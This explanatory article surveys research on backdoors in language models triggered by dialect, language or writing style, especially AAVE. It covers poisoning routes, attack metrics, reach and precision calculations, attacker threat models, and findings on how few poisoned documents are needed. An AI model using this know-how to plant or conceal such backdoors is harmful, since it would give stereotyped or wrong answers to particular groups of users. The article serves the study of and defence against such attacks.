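# Backdoors triggered by dialect, language or writing style that harm particular groups of users

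## Poisoning, backdoors and varieties of language

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input has a certain feature. In most published attacks on language models, the feature is an odd word or a fixed phrase, but it can also be a language, a dialect or a formal style. The way people write correlates with their ethnicity, region, class and age, so a backdoor triggered by a way of writing does most of its harm to one group of people, who trigger it by writing as they normally do.

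Suppose two tenants ask a chatbot the same question. One writes in Standard American English: "How come my landlord raises the rent every year?" The other writes in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak: "How come my landlord be raising the rent every year?" The first tenant gets a useful summary of leases and rent rules. The second gets a reply full of racial stereotypes, or wrong advice about tenants' rights. Neither sees the other's answer, so the second tenant has no reason to suspect that the word "be" affected the reply.

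Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tested a version of this case by fine-tuning small open models on a public question-and-answer dataset to which they had added AAVE prompts with stereotyped replies. They then measured the toxicity of the models' answers to AAVE prompts and to the same prompts in Standard American English. In the smaller of their two main models, toxicity rose more on the AAVE prompts at every amount of added data they tested, while in the larger one the pattern was erratic.

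### How a poisoned example gets in

A language model is a large set of numerical parameters used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the predictions. It usually has three stages, and in each one developers use material from strangers.

Models are pretrained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, find pretraining particularly worrying because anyone can publish a web page.

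In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, until it answers requests instead of just continuing the text. The pairs often come from users, crowdworkers or outside contractors, and a dishonest contributor can add poisoned ones. How feasible this is in practice is less clear because, as Souly and colleagues point out, researchers have studied it less than tampering with web content.

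In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A dishonest annotator can poison this process by reversing some of the choices, without writing any text. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier such attack, RankPoison, which made a model give unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a chosen word.

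Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, which covers 65 papers, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Several experiments on style and language triggers assume the attacker has this greater control, so their results may not hold for an attacker who can only contribute data.

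Many poisoning attacks involve no backdoor. If an attacker fills the web with pages claiming that some compound cures cancer, a model trained on them may repeat the claim to everyone who asks. To make a backdoor, the attacker pairs a particular feature of the input with a chosen output and leaves inputs without that feature paired with their normal outputs. The training procedure cannot distinguish the attacker's examples from the rest, so it fits the model to all of them, and a simple way to fit both sets is to use whatever feature separates them.

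### Trigger, payload and the usual measures

A backdoor's trigger is the feature that sets it off, and its payload is what the model does when the trigger is present. In the tenants' case, AAVE is the trigger and the stereotyped reply is the payload. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker controls, so 40 examples in a set of 4,000 is a rate of 1%.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. This is easy to count when the payload is a fixed sentence and much harder when it is a tone or a stereotype. Fendley and colleagues therefore define ASR as the average of a success function *F*, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so that a mildly insulting answer can count for less than a vicious one. In simplified form, for *N* triggered inputs:

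$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(\text{output}_i)$$

The choice of *F* affects the measured success rate. Abbas and colleagues scored their models' answers with a toxicity classifier and also had GPT-4o check them for stereotypes. In some runs, the classifier gave low scores to answers in which GPT-4o found a lot of stereotyping. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers scored the payload in the same way.

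Clean accuracy is how well the poisoned model does on inputs without the trigger. For tasks with no single right answer, researchers substitute another measure of quality. Attackers want clean accuracy to be high, since a model that fails ordinary tests attracts attention. Souly and colleagues also report near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs carrying a similar but different trigger on which the model still behaves normally. A near-trigger for a nonsense string is another nonsense string, whereas for a dialect it would be other people's everyday writing, perhaps a neighbouring dialect or casual texting.

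A model whose backdoor trigger is a particular nonsense string passes a test of clean accuracy because the test set will almost never contain that string by chance. When the trigger is AAVE, the model passes only if whoever assembled the test set left AAVE out or included too little to change the average much.

### The training objective

The standard recipe for a backdoor is to fit the clean examples and the poisoned examples together. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write it as:

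$$\theta_P=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\sum_{(x^{*},y_t)\in D_p}L\big(f(x^{*};\theta),y_t\big)\right]$$

θ stands for the model's parameters and *f*(*x*; θ) for its output on input *x*. *D<sub>c</sub>* is the clean set, with normal answers *y*. *D<sub>p</sub>* is the poisoned set, in which each input *x*\* carries the trigger and is paired with the attacker's output *y<sub>t</sub>*. The loss *L* measures how far the model's output is from the one in the training data. For a chatbot, this is usually the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the response. Minimising the first sum keeps the model's behaviour normal on clean inputs, and minimising the second plants the backdoor.

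A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data minimises both parts of this expression together. An attacker who runs the training can do more, such as changing the weight of each part. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, defines the objective with a separate average for each set, which gives a small poisoned set as much weight as a large clean one.

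The two sums conflict only where the clean data also contains the trigger. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers typically pick low-frequency triggers. The formula suggests a reason, since a string that hardly ever occurs in clean text leaves almost nothing in the first sum to counteract the backdoor. A dialect with millions of speakers may be common in clean data. If the clean set contains many AAVE questions with ordinary answers, those examples counteract the poisoned ones, and the backdoor should be harder to plant. A training set with little AAVE would leave AAVE speakers more exposed, regardless of the attacker's skill.

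### Who supplies the trigger

Early backdoor attacks on text models used rare tokens such as "cf" as triggers. Ordinary users don't type these tokens, so the attacker has to supply the trigger while the model is in use, for instance by adding it to an abusive comment to get the comment past a moderation filter.

A proxy trigger is a feature of some users' ordinary writing that correlates with membership of a group. After planting the backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to do anything more, because these users produce the trigger themselves. In Fendley and colleagues' terms, this is an "identity trigger" at test time, because the attacker applies the mathematical identity function, which leaves the input unchanged.

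Who triggers a backdoor can also indicate whom it harms. Wang and colleagues, in the ConfGuard paper, separate backdoors "triggered by attacker", where the victim is the company providing the model, from those "triggered by user", where the victims are the users. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Invitation Trap*, draw a similar distinction and say that researchers have relatively overlooked attacks on users. In their own attack, the compromised model suggests a follow-up topic and delivers the payload if the user accepts, so a trigger can come from the user without being a proxy for any group. A politician's name would be another example, since it picks out people asking about that politician, whoever they are.

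Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadLingual*, use a whole language as the trigger and argue that this lets an attacker choose the victims. Any uninformed user might activate a backdoor that has a conventional trigger, but only people who write in German will activate one triggered by German. *BadLingual* classes sentence style among the triggers that an attacker cannot use to target a group. That seems right for the styles that researchers often test, such as Biblical or Shakespearean prose, because hardly anyone habitually writes to a chatbot that way. It is more doubtful for legal drafting or teenagers' messages, because real groups of people write in those styles every day.

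The purest example so far comes from speech models. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to one particular person's natural voice, including in recordings absent from the training data. Nearly all earlier audio attacks required the attacker to add a sound or alter the recording at the time of use. When the trigger is a voice, the attacker needs no access after training, and the input contains nothing added that a filter could remove. Both points also apply to dialect triggers, although many people share a dialect.

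The idea of a trigger has broadened. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe triggers as "a class of conditional patterns rather than a single string". But most work on large language models still uses fixed words or sentences, although triggers can also exist at the level of characters and styles, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026). As a result, there is little evidence on proxy triggers.

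### Languages, dialects and registers

A language variety is any distinguishable form of language. Varieties include whole languages, such as German, and dialects, which are tied to a region or social group, such as African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They also include registers, which are tied to a situation, such as the prose of contracts. The same lawyer may write both contracts and casual messages, so register is a better guide to what someone is doing than to who they are.

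The distinction between language and dialect is mostly social and political, as the Linguistic Society of America observed in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997). People commonly call varieties of Chinese "dialects" even when their speakers cannot understand one another, but call Swedish and Norwegian separate languages even though their speakers generally can. For a backdoor, it matters how much two varieties differ in writing, not whether they are called languages or dialects. German and English share few words, so a model can tell them apart almost at once, whereas a short AAVE message may contain only one distinctive feature or none.

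The resolution followed a public dispute over the Oakland, California, school board's decision to take AAVE into account in teaching Standard English. Linguists wanted to correct the idea that the dialect was slang or bad grammar. The Linguistic Society of America stated that AAVE is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

The "be" in the second tenant's question follows one of the rules of AAVE. "She be singing" means that she sings regularly, not that she is singing now, so replacing every "is" with "be" would be wrong. Because the dialect follows rules, a model can learn it as a pattern, which it could not do with random mistakes. Researchers testing for a backdoor also have to respect these rules. They need matched pairs of prompts that have the same meaning in two varieties, and a careless conversion may change the meaning or produce sentences that no speaker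 would write.

Not every Black American uses AAVE, and those who do don't use it in every message, so even a backdoor that detected AAVE perfectly would miss some of the target group and affect some people outside it.

### Writing by a group and writing about it

Research on bias often uses "group" both for the people who write a text and for the people it mentions. For backdoors, it is important to separate these into the author group, who write the input, and the subject group, whom the input mentions. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) separates the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking.

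In several studies that appear to attack a group of users, the group is the subject of the text rather than its writer. In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) attacked classifiers that sort comments into toxic and harmless. In their main example, the classifier lets toxic comments through when they are on Jewish topics and contain an inserted trigger. This harms Jewish people, but the writer may be anyone, and is quite possibly the attacker. Fendley and colleagues describe an earlier attack that inserted references to Asian ethnicity into restaurant reviews and other texts, again regardless of the writer's background.

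A model can identify the group a text is about from names and topic words, but it has to identify the author's group from grammar, spelling and word choice, whatever the topic. Someone writing about Black history in Standard English would trigger a backdoor keyed to the subject but not one keyed to AAVE, while a tenant asking about the rent in AAVE would trigger only the second. Success with one kind of backdoor is therefore weak evidence about the other. The experiment by Abbas and colleagues involves both groups, since the trigger is how the author writes and the payload is a stereotype about people who write that way.

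### The excess effect

A high rate of bad answers to AAVE prompts does not by itself show a backdoor. The model may have treated AAVE worse before anyone tampered with it, and poisoning may have made it worse for everyone. The excess effect deals with both by subtracting twice. If *H* is the average harm in the model's answers, then:

$$E=\big(H_{\text{poisoned}}-H_{\text{clean}}\big)_{\text{triggered}}-\big(H_{\text{poisoned}}-H_{\text{clean}}\big)_{\text{matched, untriggered}}$$

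The first bracket is the rise in harm on triggered inputs after poisoning, and the second is the rise on matched inputs without the trigger. Economists call this calculation difference in differences and use it to estimate the effect of a policy that reached one region and not another. Ideally, the clean model has had the same further training without the poison, because even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and might do so unevenly across dialects.

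In the smaller LLaMA model of Abbas and colleagues, at a poisoning rate of 5%, the toxicity score on AAVE prompts rose by 23.24, from 0.60 to 23.84. On the Standard American English versions, it rose by 11.2, from 0.30 to 11.5. The excess effect is the difference between the two rises, 12.04, so nearly half of the rise on AAVE prompts also occurred on the Standard American English versions.

Whether the poisoning affected AAVE prompts more also depends on how the change is measured. The toxicity score rose by about twice as many points for AAVE prompts, but the scores for both dialects grew roughly fortyfold. Measured as a ratio, the poisoning made the model far more toxic in general and barely changed the proportion between the dialects.

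## How writing reveals group membership, and how precisely a trigger can aim

A dialect or style trigger responds to features of a text, regardless of who wrote it. The share of harm that falls on the intended group therefore depends on how many of its members write with those features and how many other people do.

### Markers in ordinary writing

Grammar gives some of the clearest signs of a dialect. Besides the habitual "be", the annotation guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists AAVE markers such as "been" for something that began long ago ("They been left"), "done" for a finished event ("I told him you done changed"), a verb without its "-s" ("He eat") and a missing "is" ("She tall"). Learners of English whose first language is Russian or Arabic often drop "is" too, because those languages usually omit the verb in the present tense. A single marker can therefore point to several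 groups.

In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) studied which spellings and constructions go with which communities, using 59.2 million tweets sent from known locations in the United States in 2013. They matched each tweet to the racial make-up of its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They then used a statistical model to learn the vocabulary that went with each demographic group, while allowing one person to write differently from tweet to tweet. The spelling "iont" (I don't) was about 930 times as likely in the African-American vocabulary as in the rest, and "talmbout" (talking about) was about 810 times as likely.

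The groups differed less in grammar. The habitual "be" appeared about 12 times as often, and "done" about 9 times as often, in tweets by users whose language the model linked to African Americans as in tweets by users whose language it linked to white people. These figures may be somewhat high, because Blodgett and colleagues had chosen the users partly by their vocabulary.

The same differences also cause errors in language-identification software. One popular program labelled 13.2% of the African-American-aligned tweets as non-English, against 7.6% of the white-aligned ones, although nearly all the rejected tweets that the researchers checked were in English. A developer who used such a program to filter English training data would discard a larger share of AAVE than of Standard English, leaving fewer clean AAVE examples to counteract a backdoor.

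Vocabulary and grammar can reveal which group a writer belongs to. In Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, speakers add the particle "lah" and often drop the subject of a sentence. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses both features to signal the dialect in test prompts. Code-switching, or moving between languages or dialects within a conversation, can also suggest where someone comes from.

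Formality is a weaker sign of who is writing, because it also varies with the task. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), people talking to an assistant used conversational and formal styles about equally often, but they leaned towards formal language when planning how to learn a skill and conversational language when planning a trip. A backdoor triggered by formal prose would therefore affect many people only during certain tasks.

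### Reach and precision

How well a trigger targets a group depends on its reach, which is the share of the group that activates it, and its precision, which is the share of people activating it who belong to the group.

Suppose the targeted group makes up 12% of a chatbot's users. A marker appears in 70% of the group's messages and 2% of everyone else's, and every marked message triggers the payload. If 1,000 users send one message each, the backdoor hits 84 of the 120 group members and about 18 of the 880 other people. Its reach is 70%, and its precision, the share of people hit who belong to the group, is 83%.

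In general, if *p* is the group's share of users, *r* is the reach and *f* is the share of other people hit:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

When the group is a minority, small changes in *f* have a large effect on precision. If the marker appears in 10% of other people's messages instead of 2%, the backdoor hits 88 of them and precision falls to 49%. Precision is below half because the marker is only seven times as common in the group's messages, while other people outnumber the group by more than seven to one.

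The ratio for the habitual "be" illustrates how precise a real marker might be. If the construction were 12 times as common in this group's messages as in everyone else's, precision would be 62%, or about three messages from outsiders for every five from group members. Reach might also be poor, since the tweets in Blodgett and colleagues' samples averaged fewer than ten words and a short message often has no room for the construction. A model could do better by learning many markers together.

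A backdoor may also fail on some triggered inputs. If the payload appears on 60% of them, regardless of who wrote them, reach drops from 70% to 42% and precision doesn't change.

### Repeated use

People usually send a chatbot more than one message. If a marker appears in a share *q* of someone's messages, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over ten messages, this chance is over 99.99% for members of the group, and 18% for other users if the marker appears in 2% of their messages. The table shows how many of 1,000 users would be hit.

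| Messages per user | Marker rate among others | Group members hit (of 120) | Others hit (of 880) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 84 | 18 | 83% |
| 1 | 10% | 84 | 88 | 49% |
| 10 | 2% | 120 | 161 | 43% |
| 10 | 10% | 120 | 573 | 17% |

After ten messages at the 2% rate, only 43% of the users hit at least once belong to the group. At the 10% rate, only 17% do, which is little better than picking users at random.

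Counting people this way ignores how often each one gets the payload. Over ten messages, a group member gets it about seven times, while most of the outsiders who get it at all get it once. The group still receives 83% of the bad answers. Whether the number of people or the number of bad answers matters more depends on the payload. One wrong answer about a drug dose can do serious damage, whereas a slightly rude tone probably has to be repeated to do so.

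The calculation assumes that each person's messages are independent and that everyone in the same category has the same marker rate, but real people have habits. If those habits were completely fixed, 70% of the group and 2% of outsiders would use the marker in every message, and nobody else would ever use it. The trigger would then fire on the same people after ten messages as after one, and precision would stay at 83%.

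Precision can fall outside the range between those two figures if group members and outsiders differ in how consistently each person uses the marker. If group members have fixed habits while outsiders' use varies independently from message to message, precision is 34% after ten messages. If the pattern is reversed, it is 87%. To estimate a trigger's precision, researchers would therefore need to follow individual users over time, not just count markers across pooled messages.

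### How well software infers traits from text

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), the best-known test of language models on this task, Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight traits of each writer. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct overall. It scored 97.8% on sex, 92.7% on place of birth, 78.3% on age and 67.8% on education.

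These scores overstate what style alone reveals. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves and scored only the traits they were at least "quite certain" of, so the test left out people whose comments revealed little. Many clues also came from content rather than style. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

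In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) came closer to real chatbot use by studying the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their self-reported traits. They removed messages in which users stated these traits outright and used an open Llama model to infer age, gender and country from the rest. They report recall for each group, which is the same quantity as reach.

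| Group | Reach | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 81% | 98% |
| India | 95% | 88% |
| Nigeria | 75% | 99% |
| Pakistan | 53% | 98% |
| Women | 50% | 76% |
| Men | 89% | 79% |
| Aged 18–24 | 69% | 60% |
| Aged 45 or over | 0% | 0% |

The high precision for country depends on who took part. The sample had no Ghanaians whom the model could mistake for Nigerians, and no Portuguese people whom it could mistake for Brazilians. Precision would probably be lower on a worldwide service. The histories also kept their topics, and the model tended to take technical questions as a sign that the user was male, which helps explain why it missed half the women. It did not identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

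A single conversation reveals much less. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, had the model Kimi K2.6 infer users' traits from conversations in a dataset of 1,500 people in 75 countries. They compared its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with the score for always guessing the most common category. Kimi scored higher than this baseline for English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9) and gender (58.6 against 49.8), but lower for age, ethnicity and education. Proficiency is the trait most directly visible in the language itself, and this result is the best evidence here that second-language writing is recognizable, although the test did not separate language errors from other clues.

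In all these experiments, a model had to guess a trait that nobody had specifically trained it to detect. A poisoned model only has to tell one way of writing from another, without working out which group writes that way.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that dialect can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't guess the user's race and nobody has planted a backdoor. They translated requests for medical, salary and legal advice into AAVE and asked three models to infer the user's race. LLaMA-3.1 answered "Black" for 14.5% of the AAVE prompts and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%. OLMo-2 never did, yet its advice changed the most when the prompts switched to AAVE. A low score on guessing a user's race is therefore poor evidence that a dialect trigger would fail.

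### What models represent about their users

Some researchers look for information about the user inside the model, usually by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the model's internal activations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status on users' self-introductions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced through individual neurons how a model inferred a user's gender from stated interests, such as lifting heavy weights. Both papers concern what users say about themselves more than their writing style.

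High probe accuracy can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the model builds a picture of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the same conversations without a language model, using only counts of short sequences of words and letters, and reached 92% to 98%. The wording alone was enough to explain the probes' accuracy, though Garg notes that this doesn't prove the model has no picture of its user.

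The conversations were also synthetic, written by chatbots playing users with particular traits. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 88% for age and 76% for gender. The classifiers had partly learned GPT-3.5's own style. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the best probes scored only around 70 on real conversations, even when choosing between two equally common categories.

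If an attacker uses machine-written AAVE to plant a dialect backdoor, the model may learn the quirks of the text generator, and real speakers may trigger the backdoor less often than test prompts from the same generator do. *Dialect vs Demographics* acknowledges that its synthetic prompts may not capture the full range of native usage.

### People who change or share a style

Speakers of a dialect don't necessarily use it with machines. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States about speech recognition. Participants described switching dialects and over-pronouncing words to make the software work. Voice assistant users in *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) also shifted towards white American English. But a text chatbot that understands AAVE doesn't give people the same immediate reason to change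 their language as a speech recogniser that fails.

In typed messages, people may instead be less formal with chatbots than with other people. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), users' messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, and 5.3% higher for grammar, than messages to AI assistants. Users might therefore write more dialect to a chatbot, although hurried writing is not the same as dialect. However, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people adapt to a language model's style about as much as they adapt to other people's, so a model that always replies in Standard English could gradually draw users away from their dialect.

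There is more direct evidence on how people choose between whole languages. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba hold two short conversations with a chatbot. Most people on these islands speak Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. The creole is the main home language of 78.8% of people in Curaçao. Yet the students wrote mostly in English, and the creole and Spanish together made up only 15% of messages about university life and 24% of messages about local food and culture. University students are used to studying in English, so other residents might behave differently. Still, anyone who used census figures on home language to estimate the reach of a trigger based on the creole would badly overestimate it.

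Style-shifting lowers precision as well as reach. If members of the 12% group used the marker in 20% of their messages instead of 70%, while everyone else stayed at 2%, precision for a single message would fall from 83% to 58%.

Outsiders who use the dialect also make a trigger less precise, and their number can grow as slang spreads. Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings from earlier research on AAVE pronunciation, and all but "brotha" were more common in the African-American vocabulary. "Brotha" was apparently an exception because everyone had started using it. A participant in *Designing for Harm Reduction* noticed that voice assistants understood Black slang only once it had become mainstream online. A trigger based on slang could therefore lose precision after the attacker has planted it, even if nobody changes the model, though grammar probably spreads more slowly.

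A language shared by many nations is a poor trigger for targeting any one of them. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in an article also titled *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT*, estimate that over a billion people speak varieties such as Indian, Nigerian, Irish and African-American English. Many of them can write English with no obvious local features. When users in Zaman and Garimella's study did so, the model tended to place them in the United States. Portuguese identified Brazilians much more reliably, but a Portuguese trigger on a worldwide service would also affect people in Portugal, Angola and Mozambique.

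Papiamentu/o has far fewer speakers, perhaps 250,000 to 350,000. People on the two islands speak essentially the same language but spell it differently, so their writing can show which island they are from where their speech might not.

AI writing assistants complicate this because the text that reaches a model may no longer be in the user's own style. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared emails written by people with emails written by language models. The human emails varied widely in tone, and became more formal and more empathetic when a model rewrote them. If assistants removed a dialect marker from half of the messages containing it, regardless of who wrote them, reach in the worked example would halve to 35% and precision would stay at 83%. If mainly the dialect's speakers used assistants, precision would fall too. If the trigger were formal writing, assistants would add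 it to messages from people who never write formally themselves.

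## Who could plant such a backdoor, and how much data it takes

An attacker needs some access to the training data or the model to plant a dialect backdoor. In published attacks, this access ranges from being able to post a web page to having full control of the model, and the type of access affects how much poisoned data the attacker needs.

### Possible attackers

The attacker with the least access can only put text on the web and hope that developers collect it. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about a translation system's design and has no direct access to its training set. They put mistranslations of a phrase about refugees into bilingual news pages and ran software that extracts translated sentences from the web. The software kept 35.2% of the altered sentence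 pairs, compared with 42.3% of the same pairs when the translations were correct.

Other web text is much less likely to reach a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attempt to add a comment to a web page has a 0.13% chance of getting it into the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would need to try about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. Image datasets may be cheaper to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images would cost about $60.

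An attacker who plants poisoned text on the web also can't control what developers do after pretraining. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, after fine-tuning on clean data that included correct translations of the trigger, a backdoor from the earlier training had an average success rate of at most 3%. For large language models, Souly and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether backdoors survive later training.

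A contributor to a shared fine-tuning dataset can influence the finished model more directly, because developers use far fewer examples at this stage and choose them to shape the model's answers. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker is a third-party data supplier who cannot change the training procedure or see what users later type. The trigger was an emotional writing style. They poisoned 364 of about 36,400 instructions, and a similar share of the data for two classification tasks. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on their four main models.

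In the BadFair study, Xue and colleagues give their attacker similar access. The attacker tampers with a small part of a public dataset of comments, perhaps to manipulate public opinion or cause chaos. A dishonest contributor could also carry out the attack in the AAVE experiment by Abbas and colleagues, because it only adds examples to a public dataset. They added between about 4 and 200, depending on the run.

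Hired annotators influence a model through their judgements. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an annotator who can alter a small part of the preference data but doesn't know how the developer will train on it. The backdoored model gives harmful answers to violent requests from people who write angrily. Dutta and colleagues chose this group because they thought its members were more likely to act on the answers. They suggest that an attacker could instead target people by demographic attributes.

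The annotator in *GREAT* both adds angry phrases to the prompts and marks the wrong answer as better. Someone hired only to compare answers could not edit the prompts. If the trigger were a dialect, some prompts would already contain it, so this person could simply mark the wrong answers to those prompts as better, but only for as many as the employer happened to assign.

An insider can also remove or withhold training data. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a joint project to train a legal model, in which one participant withholds every document about a particular statute. An insider who removed ordinary AAVE examples would make a dialect backdoor easier to plant. Faulty language-identification software can remove these examples by accident, with the same effect.

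The provider of a tampered model has the most control. *BadLingual* (Wang et al.) assumes a provider who picks a group of speakers, trains a model to mistreat them and releases it publicly. The paper suggests motives such as stirring up ethnic or regional conflict and leading speakers of one language into mistakes. The model must work normally in every other language, partly so that other users won't notice anything wrong.

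A provider can choose the whole training set, so ordinary text in the target language is no obstacle. Some attacks need no training. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* includes one in which the provider hides the backdoor in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The provider still has to persuade people to use the model, whereas someone who poisons a popular dataset benefits from the reputation of whoever trains on it.

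### When the victim supplies the trigger

In the ConfGuard paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that who plants a backdoor depends on whether attackers or users trigger it. When attackers supply the trigger, the backdoor comes from outside data or a third-party model that the provider has used. For triggers supplied by users, they give the example of a dishonest provider whose model gives manipulative answers to anyone who mentions Donald Trump.

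A poisoned dialect dataset would fit neither case exactly. The attacker could be an outsider, the users would supply the trigger, and the company would be a second victim, unaware that its model was harming anyone. *The Invitation Trap*, by Wang and colleagues, allows for this combination. It assumes an attacker who can plant a backdoor, possibly by poisoning data, but who "neither can nor needs to" control the model while people use it.

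Backdoors that users can trigger accidentally have existed since at least 2021, when Wallace, Zhao and colleagues published *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They used 50 poisoned examples to make a sentiment classifier frequently label text containing "James Bond" as positive. Anyone writing about the films could trigger it.

The attacker can also write the triggering text. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* describes an attacker who sends a company an email or support ticket with some sentences in a Biblical or poetic style. The company's AI assistant then inserts a link chosen by the attacker into its summary or draft reply. The attacker chooses which company to target and when.

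An attacker who uses a dialect as the trigger cannot delay the attack until the model is popular, spare particular speakers or stop the attack once it attracts attention. The backdoor starts working as soon as anyone, including the developer's own testers, writes to the model in the dialect.

Each activation also produces a bad answer that a user could report. If a backdoor affected 100,000 messages a day and one bad answer in 10,000 led to a complaint, the developer would receive about ten complaints a day. By contrast, someone who used a secret phrase to get a few abusive comments past a filter would have no reason to report it.

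Still, a complaint may not reveal the cause. People know that chatbots make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues note in *The Invitation Trap* that harmful output can pass as a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces without an attacker's involvement. They expect insults and dangerous advice to be easier to notice than false information mixed with facts. If a support worker checked a complaint about wrong advice by retyping the user's question in Standard English, the model would give a good answer, and the worker might conclude that the error was a one-off.

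The attacker's motive is probably different too, because getting a comment past a filter benefits the attacker directly, while a dialect backdoor mostly harms other people. It would suit someone who is hostile to the group, wants to provoke conflict or hopes to discredit the company that runs the model, in which case complaints would help the attacker.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

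Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Because larger models train on more text, the attacker would have to produce more text to poison them. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published what was then the largest test of this assumption.

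They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set in which a fixed trigger string preceded gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until the string appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

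Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other payloads. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German after the trigger. German was the payload, so the experiment provides little evidence about German as a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and they found similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

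According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated this result as evidence against the idea that larger datasets dilute poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the payload in the main experiment was gibberish and that the largest model was much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more examples, and a stereotyped answer that fits the question is more complex than gibberish.

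Later papers have used the figure of 250 more often than they have tested it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained models on poisoned text, but they measured the loss of quality on clean text, not how well a backdoor worked.

The most important limit in applying this result to dialects is that the trigger was a string that almost never appeared in the clean data, so adding more clean data did little to counteract the backdoor.

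### Clean text in the same dialect

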